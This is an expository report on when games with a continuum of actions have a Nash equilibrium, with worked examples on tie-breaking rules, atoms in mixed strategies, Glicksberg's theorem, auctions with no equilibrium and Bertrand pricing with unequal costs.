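# Tie-breaking rules and atoms in mixed strategies: when games with a continuum of actions have an equilibrium

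## Games with a continuum of actions and what an existence proof needs

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player that depends on what everyone does. Many of the games economists study have a continuum of actions. For example, a firm can set any price, a bidder can bid any amount, and a politician can take any position on a line of policies. The best-known solution concept for such games is the Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategy for each player such that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has a Nash equilibrium, provided players may randomise.

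With a continuum of actions, an equilibrium is guaranteed only under further conditions, above all that payoffs vary continuously, and in practice they often jump. Reny (2020), in *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*, lists the standard cases. A firm loses its customers when its price rises past the lowest rival price, a bidder's payoff jumps when a losing bid becomes a winning one, and a politician's payoff jumps when a small shift in policy brings in the last votes needed. In games like these, whether an equilibrium exists can depend on who gets the customer or the object when two players choose the same number.

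### A pricing game

Two shops sell the same good, which costs them nothing to supply. One customer will pay up to 1 for it. The shops set prices between 0 and 1 at the same time, and the customer buys from the cheaper one. A shop that charges p against a rival's q earns p if p < q and 0 if p > q. If p = q, the prices do not determine who makes the sale. A *tie* is a profile of actions (one action per player) that leaves the outcome open in this way. The *tie-breaking rule*, or sharing rule, specifies what each player receives in a tie. Here the customer tosses a coin, so each shop earns p/2 on average. Most models fix the rule in advance, but Simon and Zame (1990), in *Discontinuous Games and Endogenous Sharing Rules*, treat it as part of the solution.

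A *best response* is an action that gives a player the highest possible payoff, given what the others do. Suppose prices come in whole cents and the rival charges 0.50. A shop earns 0.49 by charging 0.49, 0.25 by matching the rival, and nothing by charging more, so 0.49 is the best response. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. When prices can take any value in [0, 1], both shops charging 0 is an equilibrium, because each earns nothing and would still earn nothing if it raised its price.

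Now suppose both shops charge 0.02, so each earns 0.01. A shop that lowers its price to 0.0199 takes the whole sale and nearly doubles its income. The pair of prices is therefore not an equilibrium, but no deviation can add as much as 0.01. An *ε-equilibrium* is a strategy profile from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating, so this pair is a 0.01-equilibrium.

### Mixed strategies and atoms

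A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. With finitely many actions, it can be written as a list of probabilities. On an interval, it is a probability measure, which assigns a probability to every subinterval and to every set built from subintervals in countably many steps. An *atom* of a mixed strategy is a single action played with positive probability. A shop that always charges 0.60 has one atom, of size 1. A shop that draws its price uniformly from [0, 1] has no atoms, because each particular price has probability zero, even though the price lands between 0.30 and 0.40 with probability 0.1. Such a strategy is called *atomless*, or spread out. Strategies that combine atoms with a spread-out part are common.

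Flesch, Kops and colleagues (2025), in *A general definition of perfect equilibrium*, point out that no strategy on the unit interval can play every action with positive probability. At most ten actions can have probability 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on, so the actions with positive probability, called atoms, are countable, while the interval is uncountable. A probability measure in the usual sense is countably additive, meaning that the probabilities of any sequence of disjoint sets add up to the probability of their union. Finitely additive strategies are a wider class that drops this requirement for infinite sequences. In this report, "mixed strategy" means a countably additive one unless stated otherwise.

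Players randomise independently. If player 1 uses f, player 2 uses g, and u is player 1's payoff function, then the expected payoff is

E(f, g) = ∫∫ u(x, y) df(x) dg(y).

Jumps in u survive this averaging at atoms. Against a rival who draws a price uniformly, a shop charging p undercuts with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, which is a smooth function of p. Ties have probability zero, so the coin toss doesn't matter. If the rival instead charges exactly 0.60 with probability one half and otherwise draws uniformly, a price just under 0.60 earns about 0.42, a price of 0.60 earns 0.27, and a price just above 0.60 earns about 0.12.

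### The theorems of Nash and Glicksberg

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and finitely many actions has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Extensions to infinite action sets had begun even earlier. According to Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, Ville showed in 1938 that zero-sum games on the unit interval (games in which one player's gain is the other's loss) have equilibria if payoffs are continuous. The general statement came in a five-page note, Glicksberg (1952), *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*:

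*If a game has finitely many players, each action set is compact, and each payoff is a continuous function of the whole action profile, then the game has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies.*

For a set of numbers, compact means closed and bounded: [0, 1] qualifies, while [0, 1) does not, because its actions can approach a limit that is missing. (Glicksberg also assumes that the action spaces are Hausdorff, a mild condition that intervals satisfy.)

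A small continuous game shows what the theorem delivers. Adam, Horčík and colleagues (2020), in *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games*, use one in which player 1 picks x and player 2 picks y, both in [−1, 1], and player 2 pays player 1 the amount

5xy − 2x² − 2xy² − y.

No pair of single actions is an equilibrium. Player 2's best response is always an endpoint, 1 or −1. If y = 1, player 1's best response is x = 0.75, and player 2 would then do better with −1. If y = −1, player 1's best response is x = −1, and player 2 would then do better with 1. In equilibrium, player 1 plays x = 0.2, and player 2 plays 1 with probability 0.78 and −1 with probability 0.22. Player 1's expected payoff against this mixture is 0.8x − 2x² − 0.56, which has its maximum, −0.48, at x = 0.2. When x = 0.2, player 2's loss is −0.08 − 0.4y², which is lowest at both endpoints, so player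 2 is willing to mix between them.

It is enough to check deviations to single actions, as in that example. A mixed deviation earns an average of what its actions earn, so at least one of those actions earns at least as much. *The Reverse Mathematics of Mixed Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Peng and Peng, 2026) defines equilibrium using only single-action deviations.

Adam and colleagues note that in some continuous games, every equilibrium spreads probability over uncountably many actions. Even for these games, Peng and Peng obtain approximate equilibria in which each player uses only finitely many actions.

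### The proof, step by step

The proof works in the *mixed extension*, the game whose actions are the mixed strategies of the original one, and requires a notion of closeness between mixed strategies. A sequence of mixed strategies *converges weakly* to μ if, for every continuous function h on the action set, the expected value of h along the sequence tends to its expected value under μ. Atoms can disappear in the limit, since the strategies that put probability 1/n on each of 1/n, 2/n, …, 1 converge weakly to the uniform distribution on [0, 1]. The uniform distributions on [1 − 1/n, 1] converge weakly to an atom at 1, so a limit can also have an atom when no strategy in the sequence does.

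We use weak convergence because it makes the set of mixed strategies compact whenever the set of actions is compact. This would fail if we required the probability of every set to converge. The strategies "1 − 1/n for certain" would then have no limit, since the set containing only the number 1 has probability zero under each of them. Working with weak convergence also requires a condition on the payoffs. If u is continuous, E(f, g) is jointly continuous in f and g, and Glicksberg's argument for two players runs as follows.

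For each opponent strategy g, a best response exists because E(f, g) is a continuous function of f on a compact set and therefore attains its maximum.

*The best responses to a strategy g form a convex set.* If f and f′ both give a player the maximum payoff v against g, then using f with probability λ and f′ otherwise gives λv + (1 − λ)v = v, so the mixture is also a best response.

*Best responses have a closed graph.* Suppose each fₙ is a best response to gₙ, and that fₙ tends to f and gₙ to g. Then E(fₙ, gₙ) ≥ E(h, gₙ) for any alternative h. Both sides converge, so E(f, g) ≥ E(h, g), and f is a best response to g.

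Kakutani's theorem of 1941 says that if a map sends each point of a compact convex set to a non-empty convex subset of that set, and has a closed graph, then some point belongs to its own image. In a game, the best-response map sends each strategy profile to the set of profiles made up of best responses to it. If this map meets the theorem's conditions, some profile belongs to its own set of best responses, which makes it a Nash equilibrium by definition.

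Nash's proof for finite games has the same structure, but Kakutani's theorem applies directly there because finitely many weights describe a mixed strategy. On an interval, finitely many numbers are not enough to describe every mixed strategy. Glicksberg extended the theorem to such spaces. He approximated the strategy set by the region spanned by finitely many of its points, applied Kakutani's theorem to a slightly thickened version of the map, and then made the approximation finer. The map's closed graph also ensures that a limit of these approximate fixed points is a true fixed point.

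Economists still check the same conditions when they apply the theorem. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) verifies that best replies exist, that they form convex and compact sets, and that their graph is closed, before concluding that an equilibrium exists. In *Fundamental Solution Concepts*, Wolitzky (2024) teaches a version for single actions, where convexity requires an extra assumption about how each player's payoff depends on their own action. In the mixed extension, averaging payoffs over actions makes the sets of best replies convex without that assumption.

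### What a jump breaks

In the example of the two shops, if the rival charges 1, a price of 1 − 1/n wins the sale and earns 1 − 1/n. As n grows, these strategies converge weakly to charging 1 for certain, and their payoffs converge to 1. But charging 1 produces a tie, which pays 1/2, so E is no longer continuous.

Both players' expected payoffs can drop at the same limit. Reny gives an example of a first-price auction (the higher bidder wins and pays the winning bid) with two bidders, whose valuations are independent and uniform between 1 and 3, and a fair coin to break ties. Suppose each bids 1 − 1/n if their valuation is at most 2, and 1 if it is higher. Each bidder's expected payoff is then 5/8 + 1/(8n). In the limit, both always bid 1 and each expects only 1/2. Along the sequence, a bidder with a valuation above 2 always outbids one with a lower valuation by 1/n. In the limit these two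 bidders tie, and the coin gives the object to the one with the lower valuation half the time.

The first step of the proof clearly fails. If a rival charges 0.50, a firm earns more at 0.499 than at 0.49, and more still at 0.4999, but only 0.25 at 0.50. Its payoff approaches 0.50 as its price rises toward 0.50, but no price attains that payoff, so the set of best responses is empty.

The graph of best responses can fail to be closed even when best responses always exist. Reny cites a payoff function from a 1958 paper by Sion. If player 2's number is at most 1/2, player 1 earns 1 by choosing 0. If it is above 1/2, player 1 earns 1 by choosing 1. Any other choice earns 0. The only best response to 1/2 + 1/n is therefore 1 for every n from 2 on, but the only best response to the limit, 1/2, is 0.

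The best-reply sets remain convex without continuity, because the averaging argument never used it. But Kakutani's theorem also requires the sets to be nonempty and their graph to be closed, and either condition can fail. Khan and colleagues are right that the standard arguments break down without compactness and joint continuity, but an equilibrium may still exist. In the pricing game, payoffs jump at every tie above zero, yet there is an equilibrium at a price of zero.

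### Half of continuity

Some steps need only upper or lower semicontinuity, which are each weaker than continuity. A function is *upper semicontinuous* if its value at a point can jump above the nearby values but never below them. An example is the function that equals 1 at x = 1 and 0 everywhere else. A function is *lower semicontinuous* if its value can jump below the nearby values but never above them, like the function that equals 0 at x = 1 and 1 everywhere else. A continuous function is both. An upper semicontinuous function on a compact set attains its maximum, so upper semicontinuity is enough for best responses to exist.

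In the pricing game, the tie-breaking rule determines whether a shop's payoff at a tie is upper semicontinuous, lower semicontinuous or neither in its own price. Suppose the rival charges 0.50. Shop 1's payoff approaches 0.50 as its price rises towards 0.50, and is 0 at any higher price. If the rule gives shop 1 the customer, its payoff at the tie is 0.50, so the payoff is upper semicontinuous and matching the rival is a best response. If the rule gives shop 2 the customer, shop 1's payoff at the tie is 0, so the payoff is lower semicontinuous. A coin toss gives shop 1 an expected payoff of 0.25 at the tie, so the payoff is neither. The two shops' payoffs cannot both be upper semicontinuous at this tie, because each shop would have to receive 0.50 and the sale brings in only 0.50 in total.

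## How a tie can leave a player without a best response

Suppose a person can name any number below 1 and receives that amount of money. Whatever number x the person names, the number halfway between x and 1 would have paid more, so no choice is best. The payoffs have a *supremum* of 1 (the smallest number that none of them exceeds) but no maximum.

Here the action set is not compact, because 1 is missing from it. A jump in payoffs can also leave a player without a best response, even on a compact set. If the person may name any number from 0 to 1, but naming exactly 1 pays nothing, the payoffs still approach 1 without reaching it. Randomising doesn't help, because any mixture of these numbers pays less than 1 on average, and some single number pays more than that average. This one-player game therefore has no equilibrium, pure or mixed. It does have an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0, since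 the person can get a payoff within ε of 1.

In games with several players, a tie can create the same problem. Maskin and Riley (2000), in *Equilibrium in Sealed High Bid Auctions*, describe a buyer who values an object at 2 while the other buyers all bid 1. With one rival and a coin toss to break ties, a bid of 1 earns 0.50 on average, a bid of 1.01 earns 0.99, and a bid of 1.001 earns 0.999. The buyer can improve on any bid above 1 by bidding closer to 1, so no bid is best. This doesn't rule out an equilibrium, because the rival might bid something else. In the next example, no strategy of the rival can be part of an equilibrium.

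### Lebrun's auction

Two bidders submit sealed bids of 0 or more. The higher bidder wins the prize and pays their own bid, and a coin toss breaks ties. Bidder 1 values the prize at 0. Bidder 2's value, v, is uniform on [0, 1], and only bidder 2 knows it. Olszewski and Siegel (2023), in *Equilibrium existence in games with ties*, credit this example to Lebrun's *Existence of an Equilibrium in First Price Auctions* (1996).

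Suppose first that bidder 1 always bids 0. If bidder 2 also bids 0, the coin toss gives an expected payoff of v/2. Any bid b above 0 always wins and earns v − b. With a value of 0.60, bidder 2 earns 0.30 on average by bidding 0, 0.50 by bidding 0.10, 0.59 by bidding 0.01 and 0.599 by bidding 0.001. The supremum is 0.60, and no bid attains it. For every v above 0, the supremum is v and no bid attains it, so bidder 2 almost never has a best response.

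Now suppose that bidder 1 sometimes bids more than 0. Bidder 1 loses money by winning at any positive price and can secure a payoff of 0 by bidding 0, so in an equilibrium almost every positive bid that bidder 1 makes must be certain to lose. Let b be one of these losing bids, chosen so that bidder 1 bids b or less with positive probability. Bidder 2 must then bid more than b with probability 1, whatever the prize is worth to them. But when the prize is worth less than b to bidder 2, a bid above b wins with positive probability, at a price above that value. Bidder 2 would do better to bid 0, which never loses money.

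For example, suppose bidder 1 bids 0 half the time and 0.10 the other half. When bidder 2's value is 0.05, she must bid more than 0.10 to be certain of beating the bid of 0.10, and so loses more than 0.05 every time. A bid of 0.01 would win half the time and earn 0.02 on average.

These two cases cover every strategy of bidder 1, including mixed ones, so the auction has no equilibrium. It does have ε-equilibria. If bidder 1 bids 0 and bidder 2 bids εv, bidder 2 earns (1 − ε)v, which is within ε of the supremum, and bidder 1 cannot gain by changing its bid.

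The second case depends on the low values. If both bidders knew that bidder 2's value was 1, the auction would have an equilibrium in which bidder 2 bids 0.10. Bidder 1 would bid 0 with probability 0.9 and otherwise spread their bids between 0 and 0.10, so that the probability of a bid of z or less is 0.9/(1 − z). Any bid by bidder 2 between 0 and 0.10 would then earn 0.9, the same as a bid of 0.10, and a bid of 0 would earn only 0.45. Bidder 1 bids more than the prize is worth to them, but this costs them nothing as long as bidder 2 always bids higher, which a bidder 2 with a value of 0.05 would not do.

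### The all-pay version

In an all-pay auction, both bidders pay their own bids whether they win or lose. With the same values and coin toss, bidder 1 now loses money on any positive bid, even a losing one, and so must bid 0 in any equilibrium. Bidder 2 then gets v/2 from a bid of 0 and v − b from a bid of b above 0, as before, and again has no best response.

This argument does not depend on low values. The all-pay auction has no equilibrium even if both bidders know that the prize is worth 1 to bidder 2.

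It matters that bidder 1's value is exactly 0. Suppose it is 0.01, bidder 2's value is 1, and both bidders know this. In one equilibrium, bidder 2 draws a bid uniformly from [0, 0.01], while bidder 1 bids 0 with probability 0.99 and otherwise draws uniformly from the same interval. A bid of z in that interval earns bidder 2 (0.99 + z) − z = 0.99 for any z above 0, and earns bidder 1 0.01 × (z/0.01) − z = 0. Bidder 2 no longer has an atom at 0, so the bidders tie there with probability zero and the coin toss is irrelevant.

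Olszewski and Siegel prove more generally that an equilibrium exists in a broad class of contests, including all-pay auctions, where a fair lottery breaks ties, as long as no player has a positive probability of being the type to whom the prizes are worthless. First-price auctions need stronger assumptions. Lebrun proves that an equilibrium exists when the bidders' values are independent, all bidders have the same lowest possible value, and none of them has that value with positive probability. In the example, both bidders' lowest possible value is 0, but bidder 1 has that value for certain.

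### Changing only the rule

If bidder 2 instead wins every tie and the first-price auction is otherwise unchanged, both bidders bidding 0 is an equilibrium. Bidder 2 gets the prize for free, the best possible outcome for them. Bidder 1 gets 0 and could win only by paying a positive price for a prize worth nothing to them. With the same tie-breaking rule, these bids are also an equilibrium in the all-pay auction.

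For an equilibrium to exist, the rule must always break ties in favour of bidder 2. If bidder 1 wins ties with a probability of just 1/100, bidder 2 earns 0.99v by bidding 0 and more than that with any positive bid below v/100. The supremum of bidder 2's payoff is still v, and no bid attains it. The rest of the argument is unchanged, so there is again no equilibrium.

*Non-Price Equilibria in Markets of Discrete Goods* (2011) gives an example in which two bidders know each other's values. Alice values an item at 1 and Bob at 2. If Bob wins ties in a first-price auction, it is an equilibrium for both to bid 1. Bob earns 1, and he would lose the item if he bid less and pay more if he bid more. Alice could win only by paying more than her value.

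If Alice wins ties instead, no pair of single bids is an equilibrium. When the bids differ, the winner can bid slightly less and still win. When they are equal, they must be above 1, below 2, or both. If they are above 1, Alice is paying too much and would rather bid 0. If they are below 2, Bob would rather bid slightly more and win.

The tie-breaking rule therefore belongs in the description of a game, along with the players, their actions and their other payoffs. A claim that an auction has an equilibrium is incomplete unless it specifies the rule. *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms* (2026), which studies bidders with limited budgets, proves that an equilibrium exists under some tie-breaking rule. It notes that one may not exist under other rules, since the rule can change what bidders pay and hence what they can afford.

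Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Khan and colleagues call tie-breaking rules in auctions "an essential feature of the game's specification" and argue that changing them means analysing a different game. *Non-Price Equilibria* calls the matter "just a technical issue", because the auctions it studies have a limit of ε-equilibria under any tie-breaking rule. In the example where Alice wins ties, she can bid 1 and Bob 1.001, and neither can gain more than 0.001 by changing their bid. Bob gets the item for about 1, as he does when he wins ties.

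For this auction and for Lebrun's, the technical reading seems right, because the favourable rule gives almost the same outcome as near-optimal play under the original rule. But each game needs its own check, and Khan and colleagues are right that such checks can be subtle. In some other auctions, the tie-breaking rule has no effect because ties never occur in equilibrium. Jackson and Swinkels (1999) show this for a large class of auctions with private values in *Existence of Equilibrium in Auctions and Discontinuous Bayesian Games*.

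### No best response, no pure equilibrium, no equilibrium

A game can have an equilibrium even if a player has no best response to some strategies, because an equilibrium is a single strategy profile in which every player is best responding. In the pricing game, a shop has no best response to a price of 0.50, yet both shops charging 0 is an equilibrium. Bich and Laraki (2017), in *On the existence of approximate equilibria and sharing rule solutions*, list this kind of price competition among many discontinuous games that have a Nash equilibrium.

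A game can also lack a pure equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises) even though every player always has a best response. In Sion's game, which Reny uses as an example, player 1 earns 1 by choosing the endpoint in the same half of the interval as player 2's number, and player 2 wants player 1 to earn as little as possible. Player 1 can earn 1 against any number player 2 picks, but player 2 can hold player 1 to 0 whatever number player 1 picks, so at every pair of numbers one of them wants to change. The game does have an equilibrium in which both players randomise. If each chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, player 1 expects 1/2 and neither player can do better.

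The auction in which Alice wins ties also has an equilibrium once bidders can randomise. Bob bids 1, and Alice randomises over bids below 1 so that Bob would lose too often if he bid less. Price competition between firms with different costs can likewise have a mixed equilibrium but no pure one.

Showing that a game has no equilibrium requires ruling out every mixed strategy, as the argument for Lebrun's auction does. Maskin and Riley give another first-price auction with no equilibrium, in which buyers may decline to bid. Buyer 1 values the object at 1 or 2 with equal probability, buyer 2 values it at 1, and a coin toss breaks ties. In equilibrium, no winning bid would exceed 1, because buyer 2 would lose money by winning at a higher price, and buyer 1 could therefore win with any bid even slightly above 1.

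Suppose winning bids are sometimes below 1. Both buyers can then make a positive expected profit, whatever their values, by bidding between the lowest winning bid and 1. So neither will make a bid that has almost no chance of winning, which is possible only if both make the lowest bid with positive probability. But then they sometimes tie at a bid below 1, and at least one of them would gain by bidding slightly more.

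The winning bid must therefore always be 1. Buyer 2 must then always bid 1, since otherwise buyer 1, when their value is 1, could sometimes win at a profit with a lower bid. But if buyer 2 always bids 1, buyer 1 has no best response when their value is 2, because they win only half the time by bidding 1 and want to bid as little above 1 as possible.

*Bayesian Nash Equilibrium in First-Price Auction with Discrete Value Distributions* (2019) uses the same two buyers to explain why its model needs an extra assumption about ties. It adopts a rule from Maskin and Riley, under which tied buyers compete in a second auction that the buyer with the higher value wins. It is then an equilibrium for both buyers to bid 1.

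Lauermann and Speit (2019), in *Bidding in Common-Value Auctions With an Uncertain Number of Competitors*, find the same failure in a more natural setting than these examples, which have only a few possible values or a bidder who doesn't want the prize. In their model, bidders compete for an object worth the same to all of them, without knowing how many rivals they have. When the expected number of rivals is large and bids can take any value, no equilibrium exists, so Lauermann and Speit restrict bids to a grid. Bich and Laraki's examples of games without even a mixed equilibrium include some auctions in which bidders' private information is correlated, and some three-player games in which each player wants to move just before the others.

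A game with no equilibrium may still have an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0, as Lebrun's auction does. But Sion and Wolfe published a game in 1957 that has no ε-equilibrium when ε is small.

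## Where mixing repairs the game: single atoms and spread-out probability

Randomising cannot restore an equilibrium in Lebrun's auction. In many other games with jumps it can, because the players can mix so that the ties that matter have probability zero. If two players randomise independently, the probability that they choose the same action is

Σₓ μ₁({x}) μ₂({x}),

where μ₁({x}) and μ₂({x}) are the probabilities that their mixed strategies give to the action x. A term in this sum is positive only if both strategies have an atom at x. Players with no atom in common therefore tie with probability zero, however many atoms each of them has separately.

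### Why two players rarely share an atom

Suppose both shops in the pricing game charge 0.60 with positive probability, and one of them does so half the time. If the other cuts its price from 0.60 to 0.599, it gains 0.299 when its rival charges 0.60 and loses at most 0.001 otherwise. So 0.60 is not a best response for that shop, and it should not charge 0.60 with positive probability.

The same reasoning works in any game where a player can turn a tie into a win by a very small move. Suppose the rival has an atom of size α at x, and winning at x is worth D more to the player than tying there. If the move hardly changes the player's payoff in other cases, the player gains about αD. As the move gets smaller, any loss in those other cases shrinks, but this gain does not. A tie-breaking rule could remove one player's reason to move by giving that player the full winning payoff at x. When there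 is only one prize, the rule cannot do this for both players, so at least one of them gains by moving. The two players therefore cannot both have an atom at x in equilibrium.

Allison and Lepore (2025), in *A General Model of Bertrand–Edgeworth Duopoly*, study a broad class of pricing games with two firms, including firms with limited capacity and firms whose average cost falls and then rises. They prove that the two firms never both have an atom at the same price in equilibrium if that price is above a threshold. Above this threshold, a firm charging a given price earns more if its rival charges more than if its rival charges less. The tie-breaking rule at those prices affects neither equilibrium strategies nor payoffs.

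A new tie-breaking rule does not give a player a reason to move onto the rival's atom. The player could already get almost the full winning payoff there by choosing a slightly better price or bid. In equilibrium that move would not raise the player's payoff, and neither would a tie, since a tie never gives a higher payoff than a win.

If both players use the same strategy, they share every atom, so a symmetric equilibrium cannot have atoms where the argument applies. Stańczak and Struski (2026), in *A Reverse War of Attrition*, find this in a timing game. Two players each commit in advance to a date for an unwelcome step, such as a retailer raising its price after its costs go up. Waiting is profitable, but the last to move incurs a penalty. If both choose the same date, either would gain by moving slightly earlier, and if the dates differ, the earlier player would gain by waiting a little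 longer. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium, and its unique symmetric equilibrium spreads probability over dates without atoms.

The argument requires winning to be better than tying. Hoernig (2005), in *Bertrand Equilibria and Sharing Rules*, calls a sharing rule "tie-decreasing" if a tied firm earns less than it would by serving the whole market at the same price. Equal sharing can fail to be tie-decreasing when a firm's costs rise steeply with output. For example, suppose producing a quantity q costs q² and customers want one unit in total. At a price of 1, a firm that serves everyone earns 1 − 1 = 0, while a firm that serves half the market earns 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. Both firms charging 1 is then an equilibrium, even though they always tie, because a firm that undercut would have to serve everyone at a loss and one that raised its price would sell nothing.

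### An all-pay auction with one atom

Two bidders compete in an all-pay auction for a prize worth 2 to bidder 1 and 1 to bidder 2. Both know these values, and a coin toss breaks ties. In equilibrium, bidder 1 draws a bid uniformly from [0, 1]. Bidder 2 bids 0 with probability 1/2 and otherwise draws uniformly from the same interval.

If bidder 1 bids z, with z above 0 and at most 1, they win whenever bidder 2 bids 0 and also when bidder 2 draws a positive bid below z. The probability of winning is 1/2 + z/2, so the expected payoff is

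2(1/2 + z/2) − z = 1,

whatever z is. If bidder 2 bids z, they win with probability z and earn z − z = 0. A bid above 1 wins for certain but costs more than a bid of 1, which would also have won. Neither bidder can gain by changing strategy, and their payoffs are 1 and 0.

Bidder 2's atom at 0 doesn't prevent an equilibrium because bidder 1 has no atom there. By bidding exactly 0, bidder 1 would tie half the time and win half of those ties, for an expected payoff of 0.50 instead of 1. An equilibrium can include such a poor action as long as the player uses it with probability zero. Bidder 2 gains nothing by bidding above 0, because an extra 0.01 on the bid raises both the chance of winning and the cost by 0.01.

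The atom is also necessary. Bidder 1 can win for certain and earn 1 by bidding 1. Bids close to 0 are equally good only if they win about half the time, so bidder 2 must bid 0 about half the time. If bidder 2 always drew from the uniform distribution, a bid of z would earn bidder 1 only 2z − z = z, and bidder 1 would always bid 1.

As the prize's value to bidder 2 falls, bidder 1's bids concentrate closer to 0 and bidder 2's atom grows. As that value approaches zero, both strategies converge weakly to bidding 0 for certain. In the limit, both bidders have an atom at 0, which is why the all-pay version of Lebrun's auction has no equilibrium.

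A cap on bids can bring back a shared atom. If the bidders' values are 2 and 1 and no bid may exceed 0.40, both bidding 0.40 is an equilibrium. Bidder 1 earns 1 − 0.40 = 0.60 and bidder 2 earns 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10. A lower bid would lose, and the cap forbids the slightly higher bid that would win outright. The tie-breaking rule matters again, because bidder 2 would rather bid 0 if bidder 1 won every tie.

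Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) observe in *The all-pay auction* that many pricing games have the same structure as this auction. A firm that lowers its price gives up some profit on every sale in the hope of winning the customers who buy from the cheapest seller.

### Price competition with different costs

In Bertrand competition, firms sell identical goods and compete only on price. Suppose firm 1 can supply the good at no cost and firm 2 can supply it at a cost of 1. The only customer will pay up to 4 and buys from the firm with the lower price. If the prices are equal, a coin toss decides which firm makes the sale. A sale at price p earns firm 1 a profit of p, or firm 2 a profit of p − 1.

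The textbook prediction is that firm 1 sells at a price of 1, because firm 2 cannot go any lower without making a loss. But no pair of single prices is an equilibrium:

- If firm 1 is cheaper and charges less than 4, it can raise its price a little and still make the sale. If it charges exactly 4, firm 2 can undercut it at a profit.
- If firm 2 is cheaper and charges less than 1, it is selling at a loss and would rather not sell. If it charges 1 or more, firm 1 can undercut it and earn a positive amount.
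- If the prices are equal and above 0, firm 1 makes the sale only half the time and would do better to charge slightly less. If both are 0, firm 2 is selling at a loss half the time.

(When both prices are above 4, nobody sells, and either firm would gain by charging less.)

Erlei, in *Some forgotten equilibria of the Bertrand duopoly!?*, describes two common ways to change the game to restore a pure equilibrium. If firm 1 wins all ties, both firms charging 1 is an equilibrium. If prices must be in whole cents, firm 1 charging 1 and firm 2 charging 1.01 is an equilibrium, since firm 1 would earn only about 0.505 by matching the higher price.

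Blume (2003), in *Bertrand without fudge*, shows that neither change is necessary. In his equilibrium, firm 1 charges 1 and firm 2 draws its price uniformly from [1, 1 + h], where h is a small positive number. Only firm 1 has an atom, so the firms tie with probability zero. Firm 1 always makes the sale and earns 1. Firm 2 earns nothing, but it could do no better, because it could win the customer only by charging less than its cost.

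It remains to check that firm 1 does not want to raise its price. Let G(p) be the probability that firm 2 charges p or less, and suppose that firm 2's strategy has no atoms. At a price p above 1, firm 1 makes the sale with probability 1 − G(p) and earns p(1 − G(p)) on average. This must not exceed the 1 it gets for certain, so the requirement is

1 − G(p) ≤ 1/p for every p above 1, up to 4.

For the uniform distribution, 1 − G(p) = (1 + h − p)/h when p lies between 1 and 1 + h. Multiplying the requirement by hp and rearranging gives

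(p − 1)(h − p) ≤ 0.

Since p − 1 is positive, h can be at most p. This must hold for prices as close to 1 as we like, so h can be at most 1.

With h = 1/2, a price of 1.10 makes the sale with probability 0.80 and earns 0.88. With h = 1, the same price earns 0.99, still less than firm 1 earns by charging 1. With h = 2, it earns 1.045, so the equilibrium fails. When firm 2's prices are spread too widely, firm 1 is too unlikely to lose the sale by raising its price slightly. Blume's proof covers general demand curves. It uses the fact that the uniform density, 1/h, grows without limit as h shrinks, so the risk of losing the sale eventually outweighs the extra revenue.

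Firm 2 could not keep firm 1's price at 1 by mixing over finitely many prices. Let a be the lowest of these prices. If a is above 1, firm 1 can charge just below a, make the sale for certain and earn more than 1. For example, if firm 2's prices are 1.10, 1.20 and 1.30, firm 1 earns 1.099 by charging 1.099, whatever their probabilities. If a equals 1, both firms have an atom there, and firm 1 gains by charging slightly less. If a is below 1, firm 1 sometimes loses the sale at a price of 1, and it can do better by charging just below a, between two of firm 2's prices, or higher still.

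Infinitely many atoms can do it, though. Suppose firm 2 charges 2 with probability 1/2, 3/2 with probability 1/6, 4/3 with probability 1/12, and in general 1 + 1/n with probability 1/(n(n + 1)). The probability that it charges 1 + 1/n or more is then n/(n + 1). By charging just under 1 + 1/n, firm 1 would earn just under

(1 + 1/n) × n/(n + 1) = 1.

Firm 1 earns less at any price above 1 than at 1, so charging 1 is still its best response. Firm 2's strategy consists entirely of atoms, but they accumulate at 1, so there is no lowest one to undercut. The equilibrium requires firm 2 to put enough probability on every interval just above 1, however short. The probability that its price is above 1 and no higher than 1 + ε must be at least ε/(1 + ε).

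### Which of the equilibria are plausible

Many distributions satisfy this requirement, and all lead to the same sale at the same price. *Further results on the Bertrand game with different marginal costs* (De Nijs, 2012) gives an alternative to Blume's construction and a way to select one of the equilibria.

Blume notes that other equilibria have lower prices. For example, firm 1 could charge 0.60 while firm 2 draws its price uniformly from [0.60, 1.20]. If firm 1 raised its price to 0.70, it would make the sale with probability 5/6 and earn only about 0.58. Firm 2 often charges less than its cost, but it never has to supply the good because firm 1 is always cheaper.

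These equilibria depend on firm 2 using weakly dominated prices. A price is weakly dominated if some other price never earns less and sometimes earns more. For firm 2, a price of 0.80 can only lose money or earn nothing, while a price of 2 earns a profit if firm 1 charges more than 2 and otherwise loses nothing. A price of exactly 1 is also weakly dominated, since firm 2 can never profit from it.

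Erlei uses this last fact to defend the low-price equilibria. When firm 1 wins ties, both firms charging any common price from 0 to 1 is an equilibrium. Erlei argues that economists who reject those below 1 because firm 2's price is weakly dominated should also reject the textbook equilibrium at 1. That is a fair objection to the textbook solution in pure strategies, but it doesn't apply to Blume's equilibrium, because firm 2 charges exactly 1 with probability zero and its other prices are all undominated.

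Kartik (2010), in *A Note on Undominated Bertrand Equilibria*, proves that firm 1 sells to the whole market at firm 2's cost in every equilibrium where the firms avoid weakly dominated prices. The assumptions are mild, and the one-customer example satisfies them. The proof depends on the firms not sharing an atom.

Since firm 2 always charges more than 1, firm 1 can sell for certain at 1, and so never charges less. Suppose firm 1 sometimes charges more than 1. Firm 2 could then make a positive expected profit by charging just above 1, so it must make one in equilibrium. It therefore puts no probability on prices above firm 1's highest price, where it would sell nothing. Firm 1 also makes a positive profit, so it puts no probability on prices above firm 2's highest price. The two highest prices are therefore equal, and we call this price t.

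If firm 2 has an atom at t, it can make a profit there only if firm 1 also has an atom there. But then at least one firm would gain by charging slightly less than t. If firm 2 has no atom at t, firm 1 almost never makes the sale when it charges close to t, and it would earn more by charging 1. Both cases are impossible, so firm 1 must always charge 1.

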